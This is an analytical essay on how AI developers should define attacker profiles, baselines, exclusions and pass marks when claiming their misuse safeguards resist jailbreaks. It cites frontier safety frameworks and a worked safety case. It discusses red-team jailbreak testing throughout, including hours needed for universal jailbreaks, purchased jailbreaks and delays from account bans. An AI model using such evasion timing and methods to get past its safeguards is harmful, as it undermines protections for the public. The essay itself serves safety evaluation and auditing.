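Suppose a developer borrows the wording of Anthropic's 2025 deployment standard and claims that threat actors "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get consistent dangerous help from its model. Its red team then reports that a skilled tester needs about 50 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the same as the successful participants in Anthropic's public challenge.

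A lenient auditor takes "realistic" to mean one person with a science degree, a few hundred dollars and no experience of jailbreaking. That person would probably need far more than 50 hours, so the auditor passes the safeguards. A strict auditor takes "realistic" to mean five people with six months to spend, one of them a skilled jailbreaker. Fifty hours is little more than a week's work for the jailbreaker, so the auditor fails the safeguards.

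Both auditors have read the result correctly, and more testing would not settle their disagreement. If a better classifier raised the figure to 500 hours, the strict auditor would still fail the safeguard, because one person can work 500 hours in about three months. The developer can also wait for the result and then choose whichever meaning of "realistic" lets the safeguard pass.

### Labels without figures

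Most published descriptions of attackers are imprecise. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), written for a hypothetical developer, gives one of the more exact ones. It defines a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

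| Wording | Source | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Realistic access levels and resources" | Anthropic, 2025 | Nothing measurable | Everything |
| "Relatively small teams" | Anthropic, version 3.4 | That the group is not large | Number of people, skill, money, time |
| "Low to medium resourced actors" | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | That resources matter | How much money, and any limit on skill |
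| "Novice" | OpenAI, second version | A basic relevant technical background | People, money, time |
| "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Meta's 2025 framework | A group with limited skill | Number of people, money, time |
| "Well-resourced team" | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs | Number of people, time, access |
| "Novice actor" | Clymer and colleagues | One person, under $30,000, over two weeks | Skill at jailbreaking |

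The same person can also have a different label in each document. In the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI would call a chemistry graduate who wants to make a known chemical weapon a "novice", Anthropic would say the graduate has a "basic technical background", and Microsoft would call them "medium-skilled". By Clymer and colleagues' definition, the graduate may have too much experience to be a novice at all. An auditor therefore can't take one company's finding about novices as evidence for another's.

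Anthropic's footnote on well-resourced teams is the best definition in the three companies' frameworks. An auditor could use it to reject a test in which nobody had a doctorate. But it describes the team a model might help, and Anthropic does not say whether it also covers the "well-resourced and -staffed" attackers in its recommendation on jailbreaks.

### What reviewers have found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's 2025 policy 34%, OpenAI's framework 33% and Google DeepMind's 20%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios, and no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. The study recommends that Anthropic identify the threat actor in its deployment standard and give more detail on "realistic access levels and resources".

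These scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. A developer could describe the wrong attacker in detail and still score well. xAI had the second-highest score for modelling risks but the lowest of the twelve companies, 5%, for treating them, so a clear account of attackers does not show that a company's safeguards are strong.

Other reviewers found similar gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Frontier Risk criticises Google for not explaining where "significant" harm becomes "severe". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks also vary in how they define risk tiers and how often they require evaluations.

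The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that threat models cover attackers from novices to advanced persistent threat groups, identify the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and state which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belong to the Forum, but none of their frameworks describes a user who wants help with hacking in this much detail.

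### Seven steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. The Institute considers it "valuable" for the developer to add the threat actors and any assumptions, but its example requirement is that safeguards must prevent "users" from carrying out malicious cyberattacks. A developer that copied the example would have the same problem as the developer with the 50-hour result.

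The table puts the attacker first. Its last column describes what an auditor would notice when a developer had got a step wrong.

| Step | Common failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the attacker's skill, money, people, time and access | The developer uses a label in place of figures | Two readers give the same attacker different budgets |
| 2. State the baseline of tools | The developer compares the model with whatever is available that year | Measured uplift falls although the model has improved |
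| 3. State the harm | The developer uses an adjective such as "severe" | Nobody can say whether an attack that killed 60 people would count |
| 4. List excluded attackers, the reason for each, and the evidence that would end the exclusion | The developer gives a reason but no condition | No possible finding would change the list |
| 5. Match the testers to the attacker | The testers have less time or skill than the attacker | The developer reports the number of attempts but not who made them |
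| 6. Set the pass mark before testing | The developer judges the result after seeing it | A published percentage has no target beside it |
| 7. Say when to review the profile | The developer keeps the profile after the evidence has changed | A new model has the same profile as the old one, with no reason given |

### Describing the attacker, the baseline and the harm

Each figure in the attacker's profile should affect the test. Clymer and colleagues' novice attacker has up to $30,000, more than the $26,000 that Anthropic offered in 2025 for a universal jailbreak. A developer who names this attacker therefore has to consider jailbreaks that people buy as well as those they discover. In the example safety case, the testers have a cash budget and may look for jailbreaks on black markets. The developer also buys jailbreaks if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

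The developer needs a separate profile for each type of access, because a profile of attackers with ordinary paid accounts does not cover one who is a vetted customer or has permission to fine-tune the model.

A developer should state the year of its baseline and whether the baseline includes other companies' models. In May 2025, an auditor using the moving baseline in Anthropic's deployment standard would have found less uplift than one using the 2023 baseline in its safeguards report, because public chatbots had improved since 2023.

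The statement of harm needs a quantity, such as a number of deaths, and the level of risk the developer will accept. Clymer and colleagues combine the two by setting a limit on expected harm, for example in deaths per year. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. A developer that can't estimate probabilities can still state the size of the harm, so that an auditor can at least check whether it tested against attackers who could cause that much harm.

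### Making an exclusion testable

In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, the developer needs evidence to justify leaving out an attacker. It has to show that its model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm, and it supports this claim with experts' assessments of what the model can do. If a trial showed that the model greatly helped trained virologists, the claim would be false and the argument for releasing the model would fail.

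An entry in a list of exclusions could work in the same way. For example:

- **Excluded attacker:** state laboratories that already employ specialists in the pathogen concerned.
- **Reason:** with the unguarded model, expert teams completed 5% more of a set of laboratory tasks than without it.
- **Evidence that would end the exclusion:** a gain of more than 10% in any later trial with experts, or a confirmed case of such a laboratory using the model for weapons work.

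The figures are invented, but an outsider could use an entry like this to show that the developer must change its list. When Anthropic gave its reason for excluding state programmes in 2025, it did not describe a result that would disprove that reason.

Some exclusions also cover attackers the developer meant to stop. A company may exclude employees who can reach the model weights, but an outsider who takes over one of those employees' computers gets the same access. Similarly, if a company's deployment safeguards aren't meant to stop vetted customers, someone who steals a vetted customer's access key gets that customer's access.

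### Testers and pass marks

Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more capable than the attacker, so that the test overstates the danger. The developer hires people for their skill at evading safeguards, tells them at least as much about the safeguards as attackers could learn, and pays them for succeeding. Testers can't own shares in the company, because shareholders would profit from a release. They can attempt the harmful requests in any order and get a score for each answer, which makes their task easier than a real novice attacker's.

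According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation-state, whose full abilities are classified. A developer whose testers are less capable than the named attacker should describe that attacker as untested. This separates it from attackers the developer excludes, about whom it makes no promise, and attackers it covers, whom it has evidence the safeguard stops. Government testers could move some states out of the untested group.

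Anthropic's 2025 report departed furthest from the company's policy in how it set the pass mark. The policy required the company to "prespecify empirical evidence" that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. The report instead listed things to monitor, such as the number of active bounty hunters. Its one useful figure was an estimate of how often public jailbreaks would be available. The company promised to consider costly remedies if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently", but didn't say how much more.

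Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn testers' hours into a pass mark. They assume that safeguards reduce risk by delaying attackers, some of whom give up. If an attacker makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* a day, the work takes *r/Q* days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds *E(r)* days. The attacker's chance of success after the longer period is then the same as it would have been after the shorter one:

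*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r/Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r/Q*)

Suppose a project needs 60 answers and an attacker can use two a day. The project takes 30 days without safeguards, or 75 if finding jailbreaks adds 45. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 75, the safeguards prevent four fifths of the successes. To estimate the yearly harm, the developer multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the damage from each success. It then subtracts the harm it would expect without the model and compares the remainder with its limit.

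The method also has to include safeguards that are hard to test alongside the others. The AI Security Institute notes that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so in the model safety case, testers keep working even after they would have lost their accounts. The developer then adds the delay a ban would have caused, which it measures in a separate test of its identity checks.

A simpler pass mark is that no tester succeeds in the time the attacker would have. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of testers. If thirty testers all fail, the true success rate among similar people could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. If a developer tests only three people and all of them fail, it can claim much less.

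### When to review the profile

How quickly a developer must react depends on how long the named attacker needs to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to fix a problem or restrict access once testing predicts that risk will exceed the limit. In their simulation, which used invented settings, risk took three months to pass the limit after somebody released a universal jailbreak, so one month was fast enough. They warn that one month would be too slow if an attacker could cause the harm within days. A developer that adds an expert who has a single question to its attacker profile would therefore also have to shorten its response time.

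Reviews on fixed dates are not enough, because attackers can change between them. In its 2025 report, Anthropic promised a review before it offered new kinds of access, such as fine-tuning, in addition to its yearly review. It also listed changes in the number of potential attackers among the developments to watch for. Another good trigger would be a threat report that shows an excluded attacker using the model, as Anthropic's September 2026 cases involving state-linked biologists did.

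### Rewriting the claim so that the auditors agree

The developer with the 50-hour result could replace its claim about "realistic" resources with this one:

> Three people with undergraduate biology degrees, one of whom has a year's experience of jailbreaking, will not get useful help with a known biological weapon that could kill more than 1,000 people. They have $30,000, ordinary paid accounts and eight weeks. Useful help means answers to more than five of eight preset questions. Each answer must give at least half the detail that an unguarded model would add to what the tools of 2023 could provide. Thirty testers, each at least as skilled at jailbreaking as the team's best member, will spend up to 320 hours each. The claim fails if any of them gets useful help. The tests do not cover attacks by state laboratories. The developer will review the claim every six months and whenever a tester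 or user finds a universal jailbreak.

The measure of useful help comes from Cunningham and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's newer classifiers. The 320 hours are eight weeks of full-time work for the team's one jailbreaker.

Both auditors now have to fail the safeguards, because a skilled tester who finds a universal jailbreak in about 50 hours has used less than a sixth of the time allowed. The lenient auditor may still believe that most real attackers are lone beginners, but this is now an objection to the developer's choice of attacker and no longer affects the verdict on the test.

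The developer could instead make a much narrower claim, that the safeguard stops one person with $1,000, 20 hours and no jailbreaking experience. The fastest successful participant in Anthropic's public challenge needed an estimated 33 hours, so if the developer's testers had similar results, both auditors would pass the claim.

| Claim | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" | Pass | Fail |
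| Three people, $30,000, eight weeks | Fail | Fail |
| One beginner, $1,000, 20 hours | Pass | Pass |

The narrow claim is honest but clearly offers little assurance. A developer that published it would have to explain why it had left out a small team with two months to spend, an explanation it had avoided by using the word "realistic".

The pass mark can still change the verdict, so the developer must choose it in advance. In the public challenge, about 1.2% of the people who got past the first question went on to answer all eight. A similar result would pass if the rule allowed fewer than 2% of testers to succeed, but fail if it allowed none. The 1.2% figure would also underestimate the success rate of testers who had to use all 320 hours, because many participants in the challenge may have stopped much sooner.

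### Whether precision helps attackers

A developer could reasonably object that attackers can learn from a precise statement what they need to beat. A group that reads the rewritten claim learns that two jailbreakers working for three months would be outside the tested range. Attackers can also see from a list of exclusions whom the company does not promise to stop.

The objection is strongest for technical detail. Publishing the names of the pathogens a developer worries about, the steps where beginners get stuck and the exact test questions would give a weapon maker real help. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic shares its list of worrying CBRN capabilities only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum.

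The case for secrecy is weaker for the attacker's skill, money, people and time. Attackers already know their own budgets, and RAND publishes comparable figures for its classes of hackers. A group with more than the stated resources would learn that nobody had tested the safeguards against it, but would still not know how to defeat them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar distinction in its public description of the attacks that power plants must withstand.

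A developer can therefore write a public version containing the attacker's profile, the baseline, the harm, the exclusions and the pass mark, and a confidential version that adds the pathogens, the questions and how testers succeeded. The AI Security Institute similarly encourages developers to share their justification with relevant third parties for criticism, and suggests that they could also post redacted versions publicly.

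Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most developed rules for confidential review. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it will acknowledge each redaction in a public risk report and aim to justify it briefly. Outside reviewers get a version with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are reasonable.

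However, Anthropic requires this full review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Redacting its account of who might make a known biological weapon would not by itself trigger a review, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one. Google commits to less, saying in Frontier Risk that it may involve outside parties "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information.

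Confidential review also creates new targets. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an article in Compare the Cloud, covers a study by RUSI, a British defence research institute, of the access that developers give to outside evaluators. One of the study's authors warns that the risks of this access, including exploitation by state-sponsored hackers, "remain poorly mapped". The study concerns access to models, but a small audit firm that held several developers' confidential profiles would also be worth hacking. Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading the documents on the developer's premises.

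### Whether the numbers mean anything

Figures can also look more certain than they are. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing the most cautious value for everything risks "crying wolf". Anthropic similarly wrote in its 2025 report that nobody could quantify the risk of AI-assisted CBRN weapons from solid real-world statistics.

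This is a good reason to distrust a claim that safeguards reduce deaths by a certain number each year. It is a much weaker reason to leave out the attacker's budget, because the developer chooses that figure rather than estimating it. The $30,000 in the rewritten claim is a test condition, like the speed used in a car crash test. Two evaluators can use it to agree on whether the safeguard passed, even though it doesn't predict how much attackers will spend.

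Precise limits can still mislead if developers build safeguards that only just meet them. A model that withstands 320 hours of testing might fail after 330. An auditor can ask the developer to keep some testers working past the limit and report how long the first success takes. Readers who think the developer chose the wrong attacker could then compare that time with the time their own choice of attacker would have.
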